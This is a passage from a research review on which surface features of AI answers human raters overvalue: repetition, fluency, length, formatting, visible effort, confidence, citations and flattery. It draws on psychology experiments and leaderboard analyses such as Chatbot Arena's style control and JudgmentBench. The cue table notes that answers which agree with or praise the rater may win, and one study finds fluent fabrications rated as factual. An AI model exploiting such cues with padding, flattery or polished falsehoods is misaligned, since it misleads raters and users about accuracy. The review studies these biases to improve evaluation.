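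Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the founding experiment on repetition in 1977. According to Schwarz, participants rated their confidence that each of 60 statements was true in three sessions, held two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in more than one session. They included true ones, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and false ones, such as a claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. Participants grew more confident in a statement the more often they had seen it, whether or not it was true. Later researchers found the same pattern with marketing claims and political beliefs, and with gaps of minutes to months between exposures.

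*The truth about the truth*, a meta-analysis by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), describes two ways to measure the effect of repetition. Researchers can compare ratings of the same statement at its first and second appearance, or compare ratings of repeated statements with ratings of new ones. Silva and colleagues cite an average effect of d = 0.49 from this meta-analysis, nearly four times the d = 0.13 for print contrast. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated above a randomly chosen new one about 64% of the time at d = 0.49, and about 54% at d = 0.13.

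In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Because they were concerned about publication bias, they corrected for small-study effects, the tendency of small studies to report larger effects than big ones.

Most of these experiments repeat a statement after a delay, but an AI response may make the same point in its introduction, body and summary. The closest parallel is a 2007 study by Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues, which Schwarz describes. Participants watched a recorded group discussion and estimated what percentage of people shared an opinion expressed in it. They estimated 57% after hearing the opinion once, 67% after hearing one speaker express it three times, and 72% after hearing three speakers each express it. Repetition by one speaker therefore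 raised the estimate two-thirds as much as hearing the opinion from three speakers. However, participants were judging how popular the opinion was, not whether it was true. Raters may also find a repetitive answer tedious and mark it down.

A rater can also see the same mistake several times in a session, if several models make it or one model makes it in several answers. Some trivia experiments repeated statements after a few minutes, which is similar to the gap between rating tasks. But those experiments used isolated statements, and Weaver's team used a discussion and emails, so neither gives an effect size for AI responses. To measure one, researchers could plant a false claim in the early tasks of a randomly chosen half of the raters, then check whether those raters later choose answers containing that claim more often than the other raters do.

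### Fluency, familiarity or references

Researchers disagree about why repetition increases belief. The fluency account is that a first reading makes the second easier, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. The familiarity account is that people recognize the statement and take this as evidence that it is true, especially if they forget where they came across it. In 2017, Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed a third explanation, the referential theory. They argue that a statement seems true when its elements call up information in memory that fits together, and that repetition creates or strengthens the links between those pieces of information.

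Many findings fit all three accounts. In an experiment that Schwarz describes, merely seeing the topic "a hen's body temperature" made people more likely to accept a later claim that it is about 104°F. Seeing the topic first could have made the claim easier to read, made it feel familiar, or given people something in memory to connect it to.

Silva and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of ease of reading by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood, reversing the usual link. The reversal was harder to teach with repetition than with color contrast. In a second experiment, participants who had learned the reversed rule from color contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. If repetition worked only by making statements easier to read, they should have applied the rule to those statements too.

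Memory probably contributes to the effect in addition to fluency. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, distinguish an automatic effect of fluency from a controlled effect of recollection. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, found that retrieving a statement from memory can itself make it seem truer. A false claim that a rater has seen several times could therefore keep its advantage even in a badly written answer.

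### How far knowledge protects

Repetition can increase people's belief in a statement even when they know about its subject. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found this in a 2015 study, though researchers had long assumed that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer. Fazio's team then compared two models of how people judge a statement.

In the fluency-first model, a person who experiences ease and does not discount it says "true" without consulting memory. In the knowledge-first model, the person searches memory first and relies on ease only if the search fails. For a false statement, the models give:

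Fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Here F is the probability that ease decides the answer, K is the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge, and G is the probability of guessing "true". Suppose K = 0.9, G = 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. The fluency-first model predicts that the share of people who accept the false statement rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. The knowledge-first model predicts a rise from 5.5% to only 6.5%.

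Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion by revising the knowledge-first model to allow for people confirming truths more easily than they reject falsehoods. For example, a true statement that desert animals sleep by day closely matches the relevant memory, whereas the claim that they sleep at night matches it less well and requires the reader to notice the contradiction. With this change, neither model clearly fitted the earlier data better. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to distinguish the models partly by including blatantly false statements, strongly favored the knowledge-first model.

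In either model, repetition can sway people who know the answer but fail to retrieve it, as well as people who never knew it, such as raters working outside their expertise.

### Noticing the source

People rely less on ease or difficulty once they attribute it to something irrelevant. In the 2000 study, the rhyme effect shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to separate a saying's poetic form from its meaning. Oppenheimer found that people can even overcorrect. He gave 27 students an application essay, printed either normally or in faint, streaky text from a printer low on toner. Those with the faint copy rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 versus 4.0) and were more likely to recommend admission. These effects were large (d = 1.09 for intelligence), but estimates from 27 people are very imprecise.

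Readers can easily recognize faint toner as the reason a text is hard to read. Raters are less likely to correct for smooth prose, because they may reasonably value good writing and can't tell from the text whether it reads easily because the thinking is clear or because the prose is polished. Oppenheimer adds that people who are short of time need the source of ease or difficulty to be more obvious before they discount it. A hurried rater is therefore less likely to correct for it than a motivated one with time to think.

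### Does difficulty make people think harder?

If ease encourages acceptance, making text harder to read might encourage scrutiny. Schwarz reports an experiment that asked participants, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The biblical figure was Noah, but Moses feels familiar enough in a biblical question that many people miss the error. Although the researchers had warned participants that some questions might be faulty, 88% of those who read the question in a clear font answered "two", compared with 52% of those who read it in a hard-to-read font. The hard-to-read font may only have made Moses feel less familiar, without improving anyone's reasoning.

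In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved more reasoning problems when the problems were printed in a hard-to-read font. These included the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The result did not replicate. In 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined data from 16 experiments and found no evidence that hard-to-read fonts improved performance.

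Text that is hard to read can make people rely more on simple cues. Mohsenin and Munz (2025), in *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice*, ran six preregistered experiments in which one product had better features and the other had a better-known brand or another simple cue in its favor. In the largest, 1,807 people chose between two coffee grinders and had a chance of winning the one they picked. The share choosing the better-known brand rose from 54.2% with an easy font to 64.4% with a difficult one. In an experiment with blenders, the pattern held among participants who correctly recalled every feature, so it cannot be fully explained by people skipping the difficult text.

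Another experiment tested whether people mistook difficulty reading for difficulty choosing. A hard-to-read font raised the share choosing a recommended product from 18.0% to 34.5%. The share was only 24.5% when the researchers warned participants that the font would make reading harder.

The final experiment varied the question participants answered. When they chose which toaster they would buy, the difficult font raised the recommended toaster's share from 19.9% to 40.4%, multiplying the odds of choosing it by about 2.7. When they had to identify the toaster with the better specifications, its share rose from 9.9% to 15.9%, multiplying the odds by about 1.7, but this increase was not statistically significant. The font's effect differed significantly between the two questions, though it may still have affected answers to the second. If raters respond in the same way, cues would influence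 them more when they are asked which answer they prefer than when they are asked which is more accurate.

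## Which features of AI responses should raters overvalue, according to this research?

Raters usually can't observe an answer's accuracy, so they infer it from features they can see. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this process with the lens model, a theory of how people estimate hidden qualities from visible cues. If longer answers are slightly more accurate on average, a slight preference for length will help raters who can't check the facts. Raters overvalue length if they favor it more than that correlation justifies.

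The table applies the research on persuasion and fluency to ten kinds of cue. Each prediction concerns answers that are equally accurate and useful.

| Cue | Why raters might reward it | Predicted effect | Stronger when | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and number of points | Long answers look thorough | Longer answers win more often, unless raters find them a chore to read | Raters are tired, know little about the topic or have little at stake | Padding helps as much with careful experts as with hurried novices, or with neither |
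| Lists and headings | They look organized and make points easy to count | Formatted answers win even where the formatting is no help | Raters skim | Raters favor lists only where lists help them follow or find something |
| Visible effort or waiting time | People take work as a sign of quality and feel grateful for it | A display of work makes an answer seem better, while an unexplained wait makes it seem worse | Quality is hard to judge and raters believe good answers take work | Displays of work make no difference |
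| Confidence | People assume that a confident writer knows the subject | Confident answers win even when the evidence is weak | Raters cannot check the claims | Raters favor confidence only in well-supported answers |
| Technical language | It sounds expert but can be hard to read | Terms that raters can follow help, and terms they can't follow may hurt | Raters expect an expert answer (benefit) or don't know the terms (harm) | Familiar and unfamiliar terms have the same effect |
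| Citations | They lend the answer their sources' authority | Cited answers win even when the sources don't support them | Raters don't open the sources | Irrelevant citations give no advantage, even with hurried raters |
| Agreement and praise | People are easier on claims they already believe and on people they like | Answers that share the rater's opinion or flatter the rater win | Raters hold strong opinions (agreement) or wrote the prompt themselves (praise) | Raters scrutinize both sides equally, and praise sways bystanders as much as the person praised |
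| Warmth | People tend to agree with people they like | Warm answers win over neutral ones | Raters give little thought to the content | Warmth has the same effect however carefully raters read |
| Grammatical polish | Readers mistake ease of reading for truth or competence | Smooth answers seem more accurate | Raters see a clumsier answer alongside | Polish raises ratings of style but not of accuracy |
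| Repetition | Repeated claims feel familiar | Repeated claims seem truer, though repetitive answers may bore raters | Raters don't recall the relevant facts | Raters who met a false claim in earlier tasks accept it no more often than others |

Psychologists have tested the effects of repetition many times, but the predictions about confidence and citations are extrapolated from experiments on expert sources. Petty and colleagues, for example, varied the supposed author of a proposal, but not how confident it sounded or whether it cited anything.

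### Signs of effort

The prediction about effort comes partly from research on travel websites. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 118 people run the same flight search on two simulated sites that returned identical results, one instantly and the other after 30 or 60 seconds. When the slower site displayed a changing list of the places it was searching, 62% of people preferred it at 30 seconds and 63% at 60 seconds. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%. People disliked the wait, but seeing the work more than made up for it. In a later experiment, searching 36 other sites rather than 3 made no significant difference to the service's perceived value.

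A chatbot that lists web pages as it searches them could benefit in the same way. Contractors who see only finished answers would see no sign of this work unless the answer mentions it ("I compared 14 sources").

Whether people treat effort as a sign of quality depends on what they believe about the task. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Effort made the art seem better only to the first group. Raters who expect a capable model to answer easily might count visible effort against it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, report such a reversal for everyday creative drawings, which they call an "effort-derogation effect".

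The finding that people use effort to judge quality is also less secure than it once seemed. FORRT's *The effort heuristic* lists mixed results for a replication of the 2004 study that introduced the idea. The replicators reproduced one of two experiments, but their first attempt at the other failed and a revised attempt gave mixed results.

### When length helps and when it hurts

Extra words can persuade people even when they add no arguments. Wood and colleagues gave 120 Wisconsin students either a short or a long version of an interview containing three arguments against environmental preservation. The long version used about twice as many words to give essentially the same information. One to two weeks earlier, the students had listed what they knew about preservation and what they had done about it. Among students who had listed the least, opinions were about 1.5 points closer to the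 speaker's on a 15-point scale after the long version than after the short one. Among those who had listed the most, the difference was about 0.1 points.

Length had a significant effect among the least knowledgeable students, but the interaction between length and knowledge was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that knowledge protects people from padding. Students rated the speaker as more expert when he spoke at length, but didn't find his arguments more valid. Length may have worked by making him seem knowledgeable.

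Adding points can make a case less persuasive if the new points are weaker. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, showed 34 smokers either a US health agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. Their inclination to quit averaged 3.90 out of 7 after ten reasons and 5.36 after two. The researchers attribute this to readers averaging the strength of the reasons instead of adding it up. Participants gave the two strong reasons an average seriousness rating of 6.61 and the other eight, such as better-smelling clothes, 5.79. Using all ten raises the total from about 13 to about 60 but lowers the average from 6.61 to 5.95.

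Careful readers may be more prone to averaging. In an experiment with ten reasons to exercise and only 54 participants, the longer list reduced the intention to exercise among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but not among others. Weaver and colleagues also describe Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 study, in which nine specious arguments for an exam proposal persuaded students with no stake in it more than three strong ones did. Students with a stake in it showed the opposite pattern. But *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a 1987 experiment that compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three, found no significant main effect of either the number of arguments or involvement.

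If these findings apply to raters, adding weak points to an answer should raise its ratings from raters who only notice how many points there are and lower its ratings from those who evaluate each one. The harm might be smaller in a side-by-side comparison, because a rater can see that the ten-point answer includes everything in the two-point answer, whereas Weaver's smokers saw only one list.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply similar reasoning to raters, suggesting that raters may fall back on a "longer is better" heuristic when they are tired, don't care or have difficulty judging the content. The researchers give no data from raters to support this. They also suggest that longer answers might win because raters reward informativeness, which tends to come with length, or because raters simply prefer longer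 answers.

Fatigue could also have the opposite effect, because a tired rater may resent having to read all of a long answer. Raters who have to summarize both answers, for example, might prefer the shorter one. Someone who skims can see that an answer is long without spending much time on it, so the heuristic should be strongest among skimmers.

### Jargon and lists

Technical language can make an answer sound expert and also make it harder to read. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the rater knows the terms. A cardiologist reads "myocardial infarction" as easily as "heart attack", so the term signals competence without making the answer harder to read. A patient who doesn't know the term may be impressed or may stop reading.

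A few technical terms in otherwise plain prose might therefore appeal most to laypeople. Oppenheimer's results count somewhat against this, because replacing only a third of the eligible words in an application essay with longer synonyms lowered its score. But long words from a thesaurus are weaker evidence of expertise than a field's own vocabulary.

Researchers could separate the two effects by teaching half the raters the terms beforehand. The answers would be identical for everyone but easier for the trained raters to read. If difficulty is what puts people off, the trained raters should rate the technical version higher than the untrained raters do. The answers would need to be free of errors, because training might also help raters spot mistakes.

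It is hard to tell whether raters overvalue lists, because a list can make the content easier to examine as well as serve as a cue that the answer is organized. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* allows one feature to play both roles. Planting an error in one of the points would help to distinguish them, because raters should notice the error if the list makes them examine each point, but not if it merely makes the answer look organized.

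Researchers also need to measure whether the list helps people use the answer, for example by timing how long they take to find a fact in it. Asking which format people prefer is not enough. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu even though a one-level menu was much faster and led to fewer errors.

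### How rating differs from persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, people read or hear one message and then give their opinion on an issue, whereas raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers makes differences in length, formatting and fluency easier to notice, but it can also expose errors. If one answer dates a treaty to 1648 and the other to 1658, even a rater who knows nothing about the treaty can tell that at least one is wrong.

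Asking raters to evaluate the answers may make them more critical, but it won't necessarily reduce the influence of every cue, because instructions to judge tone or clarity direct attention to style as well as content.

Many raters have no prior opinion on the question, so a response can't sway them by agreeing with them. Raters who know little about the topic may respond more to higher stakes, as participants did in *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*. This seems to conflict with Wood and colleagues' finding that wordiness swayed the least knowledgeable readers. But a motivated novice can recognize an obviously weak argument and still miss a false date or a wrong dose. Higher stakes should therefore help novices most with errors they can spot without specialist knowledge.

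Another difference is that raters judge quality as well as truth. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of specific qualities, can mix up the two judgments. A rater who likes how an answer reads may give it a higher score for factual accuracy. They base this argument on general psychology and don't test it on raters.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that people relied more on emotion, testimony and social pressure to persuade, while language models relied more on logic, evidence and structured reasoning. Compliments were the only technique both used at similar rates. The paper links the models' techniques to the central route, but the route depends on how readers process a text. A rater who is impressed by statistics without considering what they show is using them as a cue. For AI answers, the appearance of careful argument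 may be a more important cue than the emotional appeals common in human persuasion.

### Separating persuasion from taste

If raters consistently choose warmer or longer answers, they might be using warmth or length as a shortcut to judging quality, or they might simply like warmer or longer answers. An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by independently varying the cue, the answer's real quality and how much time the rater has.

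Researchers would write an accurate answer and one with a serious error, each with and without the cue. Each rater would compare one of these four versions with the same rival answer. A random half of the raters would have three minutes, and the rest would have fifteen minutes and a search engine. Experts should confirm beforehand that the error is real and that a rater could find it in fifteen minutes. They should not define quality by what raters think of the answer, because that would repeat the problem with "strong" arguments that *A Normative And Empirical Approach* discusses.

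Researchers could raise the stakes instead of the time limit, but a bonus for choosing the more accurate answer would give raters a reason to ignore their own tastes. The cue might then lose influence even if raters had simply liked it and had not been using it as a shortcut. Requiring raters to explain their choice to a colleague would raise the stakes with less risk of this.

The following numbers are invented. They show how often raters might choose each version over the rival.

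| Version of the answer | Three minutes | Fifteen minutes, supporting the persuasion account | Fifteen minutes, not supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with the cue | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| Accurate, without the cue | 45% | 61% | 55% |
| Flawed, with the cue | 55% | 39% | 45% |
| Flawed, without the cue | 35% | 32% | 27% |

When raters have three minutes, the flawed answer with the cue does better than the accurate answer without it. In both fifteen-minute scenarios, raters notice the error more often, so the accurate answer does better. This reversal doesn't distinguish the two accounts, since people with a strong taste for the cue can also spot errors when they have time.

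The accounts differ in what happens to the cue's own effect. With three minutes, the cue raises the log-odds of choosing an answer by about 0.8. With fifteen minutes, this falls to about 0.3 in the scenario that supports the persuasion account and stays at 0.8 in the one that doesn't. The analysis should use log-odds because percentages can mislead. In the second scenario, the cue's advantage falls from 20 percentage points to 18, even though its effect on the log-odds is unchanged.

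Under the supporting scenario, such an experiment would need about 270 independent judgments in each of the eight conditions, or roughly 2,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the cue's effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the cue's effect among the hurried raters alone would take only about 200 judgments. Researchers running a small study could therefore easily find that raters reward a cue but would have little chance of discovering why.

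Even if the effect is constant, raters might still be applying a simple rule while reading carefully. To check, researchers could tell some raters that answers with the cue are no more accurate or useful than answers without it, and see whether the cue loses influence. But some raters might stop favoring the cue only because they guess the researchers want them to, which would make a taste look like a shortcut.

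## Do raters reward length, formatting, polish and signs of effort?

On public leaderboards, longer and more heavily formatted answers win more votes. It is harder to show that length or formatting itself wins those votes, because longer answers often contain more useful information. In one experiment, raters penalized factual errors less than bad grammar.

### Measuring a cue with style control

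LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control to Chatbot Arena in 2024. LMSYS is the research group that started the site. Until then, its ranking had come from an ordinary Bradley–Terry regression, in which each model has a strength β. Style control adds four terms:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here z₁ to z₄ measure how much the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each γ is the weight voters appear to give the corresponding difference. Fitting the model means finding the strengths and weights that together make the recorded votes most probable.

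The regression can separate length from a model's strength only because the models' answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose model X usually writes more than model Y and wins 60% of their comparisons. X may be better, or voters may like longer answers. But on some prompts Y writes the longer answer. If Y does better on those prompts than on the others, the regression attributes part of X's success to length.

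For length, z starts as a relative difference:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS counts length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. An answer of 520 tokens scores about 0.02 when compared with one of 500, while an answer of 40 tokens scores about 0.33 when compared with one of 20, though both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then standardizes the scores, so z = 1 means that A's relative advantage in length is one standard deviation above the average.

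The 2024 votes gave these weights:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

To turn a weight into a probability, suppose two equally strong models give answers that differ in only one feature. An answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in length wins with probability σ(0.249), or about 56%. The same advantage in lists gives σ(0.031), or about 51%. On Arena's rating scale, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, the length advantage is worth about 43 points. LMSYS doesn't report the standard deviation, so the 56% can't be converted into a number of extra words.

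Controlling for length in the regression cuts the weight on lists from 0.111 to 0.031, while controlling for formatting barely changes the weight on length. Most of the apparent preference for lists in these votes therefore overlaps with a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists.

### More recent votes

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). That project applies the same four features to its own votes and also finds that people prefer longer and more formatted answers.

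Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two later changes to the method. In August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary regression for answers based on web searches, after noticing that style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began counting votes cast in the middle of users' conversations and added two bias corrections for them, one for an advantage of the answer on the left and one for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Users may find that company's style familiar, or they may have picked one of its models because they liked it.

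The changelog, which runs to October 26, 2026, gives no new weights for length or formatting. The 2024 values therefore describe how voters reacted to models that are now more than two years old.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) provides newer estimates from about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It reconstructs each answer as it stood when the user voted, so the measurements exclude text from later in the conversation. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature.

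| Feature | Feature entered alone | With other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

(The last column uses about 127,000 votes, because some answers lacked a language measurement.)

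Formatting features tend to occur together, so the estimate from a regression that includes only one of them also reflects part of the others' association with votes. Even the 11% for bold is modest. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold text would win 52.6% of the time.

Length was associated with 8.3% higher odds in the full regression. This figure isn't comparable with those from 2024, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the plain difference in length instead of the relative difference. Their full regression also includes a measure of vocabulary that falls automatically as an answer gets longer, and this measure absorbs some of length's association with votes. The 8.3% figure therefore doesn't show that length matters less to voters than it did in 2024. When the researchers added length to a regression with only formatting features, length had the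 largest weight of any feature, as it did in LMSYS's analysis.

The strongest stable association was with word variety, which a skimming reader would have trouble seeing. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it within each stretch of 50 words. Answers with a one-standard-deviation advantage had 16.8% higher odds of winning, and the measure was nearly unrelated to length. Varied wording might make an answer more pleasant to read, or it might reflect more specific content. For example, an answer that names five different causes of a war uses more distinct words than one that describes a single cause five times.

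The association with bold was much smaller in votes cast after a conversation of several turns, while the association with varied wording changed little. The elaboration likelihood model would predict roughly this pattern if people in longer conversations read more carefully. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who continue may differ from other users in their tastes or their questions. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore draw no causal conclusion from the difference.

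None of these features helps much to predict individual votes. The regression on the models' identities and five formatting features picked the winner in 63.5% of the comparisons used to fit it. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding the language features raised it to 64.2%.

### Large differences in length

The association with length looks stronger when the gap is very large. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, which occasionally shows users a second model's reply beside one from the model they are using. Users can choose either reply or call both good or both bad. The reply on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

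These percentages count ties separately. If voters treat the left and right sides alike, and one reply is 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer reply wins 67% of comparisons, the shorter one wins 20%, and 13% are ties. Excluding ties, the longer reply wins about 77%.

A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, more than most padding would add. In some of these comparisons, the user may have asked for an essay or a program and received only one complete version. A refusal is also much shorter than a full answer, and raters have an obvious reason other than length to prefer the full answer.

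The raw win rates also combine the effect of length with the strength of the models that write long replies. Google's Gemini models gave the longest replies on Showdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without style control and fourth after adjustment for length. Some of its wins may have come from length, but a strong, wordy model would raise the win rate of long replies even if voters didn't care about length.

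Formatting mattered on Showdown too. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini tended to rank low, and both often returned plain text without Markdown, the code that chat applications display as headings, lists and bold type. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth and raised o4-mini's score without changing its rank. The application displayed replies exactly as the models returned them, so some plain replies may have been harder to use. An unformatted table, for instance, can be nearly unreadable.

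### Does slowness look like effort?

Scale AI also found that users tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load, after adjusting for length, formatting and model strength. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. This would be the effort heuristic, in which people take work as a sign of quality. Scale AI acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could also explain the result, and it doesn't publish the weight for loading time, so the size of the association is unknown.

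One such factor is the difficulty of the prompt. The regression gives each model a single strength for all prompts. But when Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, a setting that lets a model reason at length before it replies, the setting helped on difficult prompts and made little difference on easier ones. If a model also reasons for longer on difficult prompts, its slowest replies will come on the prompts where its advantage is greatest. Slow replies would then win more often even if users ignored the wait.

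Length could also contribute. Longer replies take longer to produce, and the regression assumes that each additional token has the same effect on the log-odds of winning. If the first few hundred extra tokens matter more than later ones, the regression won't fully adjust for length, and the estimated effect of loading time may include some of the effect of length.

The experiments on waiting also fit poorly with the idea that users reward delay itself. In Buell and Norton's study of travel websites, people preferred the slower site only when they could watch it search. An unexplained delay should therefore have reduced votes for the slower models. The effort heuristic remains plausible if Showdown's users saw something that looked like work, such as a reply appearing gradually on the screen.

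A platform could test the explanation by generating two replies, then delaying one by a random number of seconds, so the delay would be unrelated to the reply's quality or the prompt's difficulty. It could also test whether visible work matters more than time by showing half the users a description of the work during the wait and the other half a blank space.

### Longer answers often contain more

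Even a large dataset can't show whether voters like length itself or the content that comes with it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which one model explains its steps. Doing so makes the answer longer and may also make it more likely to be correct. If so, voters who care only about correctness would appear to favor length.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that voters give no weight to length, that an answer one standard deviation more complete than its rival gains 0.5 in log-odds, and that an answer one standard deviation longer is on average half a standard deviation more complete. A regression that includes length but not completeness would then give length a weight of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though voters ignore it. LMSYS found almost exactly this value.

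The regression could also miss a real reaction to length. If voters found long answers tiresome but valued their content, the two effects could cancel out. More votes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Adding a measure of completeness would help, but someone would first have to judge each answer's completeness without being swayed by its length.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks that have objective answers and found no clear improvement in how well the two matched. If length and formatting had nothing to do with quality, removing their influence should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks. The result is weak evidence that some of the style they removed came with real quality, although benchmarks may also measure abilities that ordinary users don't need.

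### Changing the length on purpose

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which the prompt specified as excellent, good and intermediate. Practicing lawyers then compared pairs of outputs. The higher-quality output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so lawyers who preferred it could have been responding to its length. The study also deliberately reversed which answer was longer.

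The researchers then had the model lengthen the weaker output until it was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, for example, the new version of the weaker memo had about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons, each between an excellent output they had judged before and the new, longer version of the weaker one. They had originally chosen the excellent output 70.3% of the time, but they chose it 43.7% of the time when it was the shorter of the two.

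Yang and colleagues estimate the part of the preference associated with length by assuming that being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it:

Win rate before = 50% + Q + L

Win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Here L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0 points, so length was associated with about 66% of the excellent output's original advantage. The estimate is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share is about 6% to 57%.

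This is stronger evidence than a leaderboard can provide, because the researchers changed the length themselves. But they also changed the content. A model that has to write a memo twice as long may cover more exceptions and add more analysis, some of it useful to a lawyer. No comparison group judged the original pairs a second time, so part of the drop could also have come from judging again. The experiment shows that a longer version of a supposedly weaker memo can win, but not that the lawyers rewarded length alone.

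The lawyers may have used a simple rule, responding more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was. In the study's original comparisons, they chose the higher-quality output 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% of the time when it was largest, with no significant trend. On Showdown, by contrast, the win rate rose with the size of the gap.

Formatting should be easier to test than length, because a site can display the same words with or without bold type. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of both length and formatting, but Arena's changelog contains none through October 2026. Controlled evidence on lists therefore comes mainly from small sets of counterfactual pairs, such as those Bharadwaj and colleagues showed raters.

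### Factual errors and bad grammar

Polish is another cue that raters can judge without checking any facts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer questions in about 100 words, then produce deliberately flawed answers. One prompt asked for an answer of the same length with a minor factual error, such as a made-up name or a wrong number. Other answers were too short or contained grammatical errors. Raters judged the answers with factual errors more favorably than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

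The comparison with short answers is hard to interpret because raters may prefer the full answer for its content rather than its style. A rater who notices one wrong date in a full answer may still reasonably prefer it to an answer that leaves out half of what the reader needs.

The comparison with ungrammatical answers is more troubling. A few grammatical mistakes usually don't make an answer less accurate, and most readers can still use it, but a false statement can mislead anyone who relies on it. Someone who knew about both flaws would usually mind the false statement more, at least when the fact mattered. The most likely explanation is that the raters noticed the grammatical mistakes and missed the false statement.

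The fluency account predicts that the raters believed the smoother answers more, but they may instead have marked down the flaw they could see and treated the rest of the answer as correct. To separate these explanations, a study would need to have raters judge the accuracy of true and false answers, each in a smooth and a clumsy version.

Grammar probably decides fewer comparisons today than it did in Wu and Aji's experiment, because leading models rarely make grammatical mistakes.

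Polish can still matter when one text is smoother than the other. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared human-written scientific texts with versions improved by language models. Raters tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. The clarity result is unsurprising, since people who prompt a model to improve a text often ask for clarity. If the changes made the texts clearer, raters were rewarding a real improvement.

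Five of the raters discussed their choices in interviews afterward and mentioned limited variety in wording and sentence length among the signs that a model had helped with a text. This fits the finding that varied wording correlates with winning votes on Compar:IA, but five interviews and a correlation are weak evidence that readers dislike a lack of variety.

### Polished false statements

An experiment with 81 participants appears to show that people trust fluent text whether or not it is true. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each participant read three short academic summaries, one each about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others were fabrications in the same scholarly style, including an account of silk production under a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Participants rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely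 factual).

Without labels, the false summaries averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers call this a "fluency trap". In comments, one participant described the texts as believable and well written, and another reported judging them by their wording and flow.

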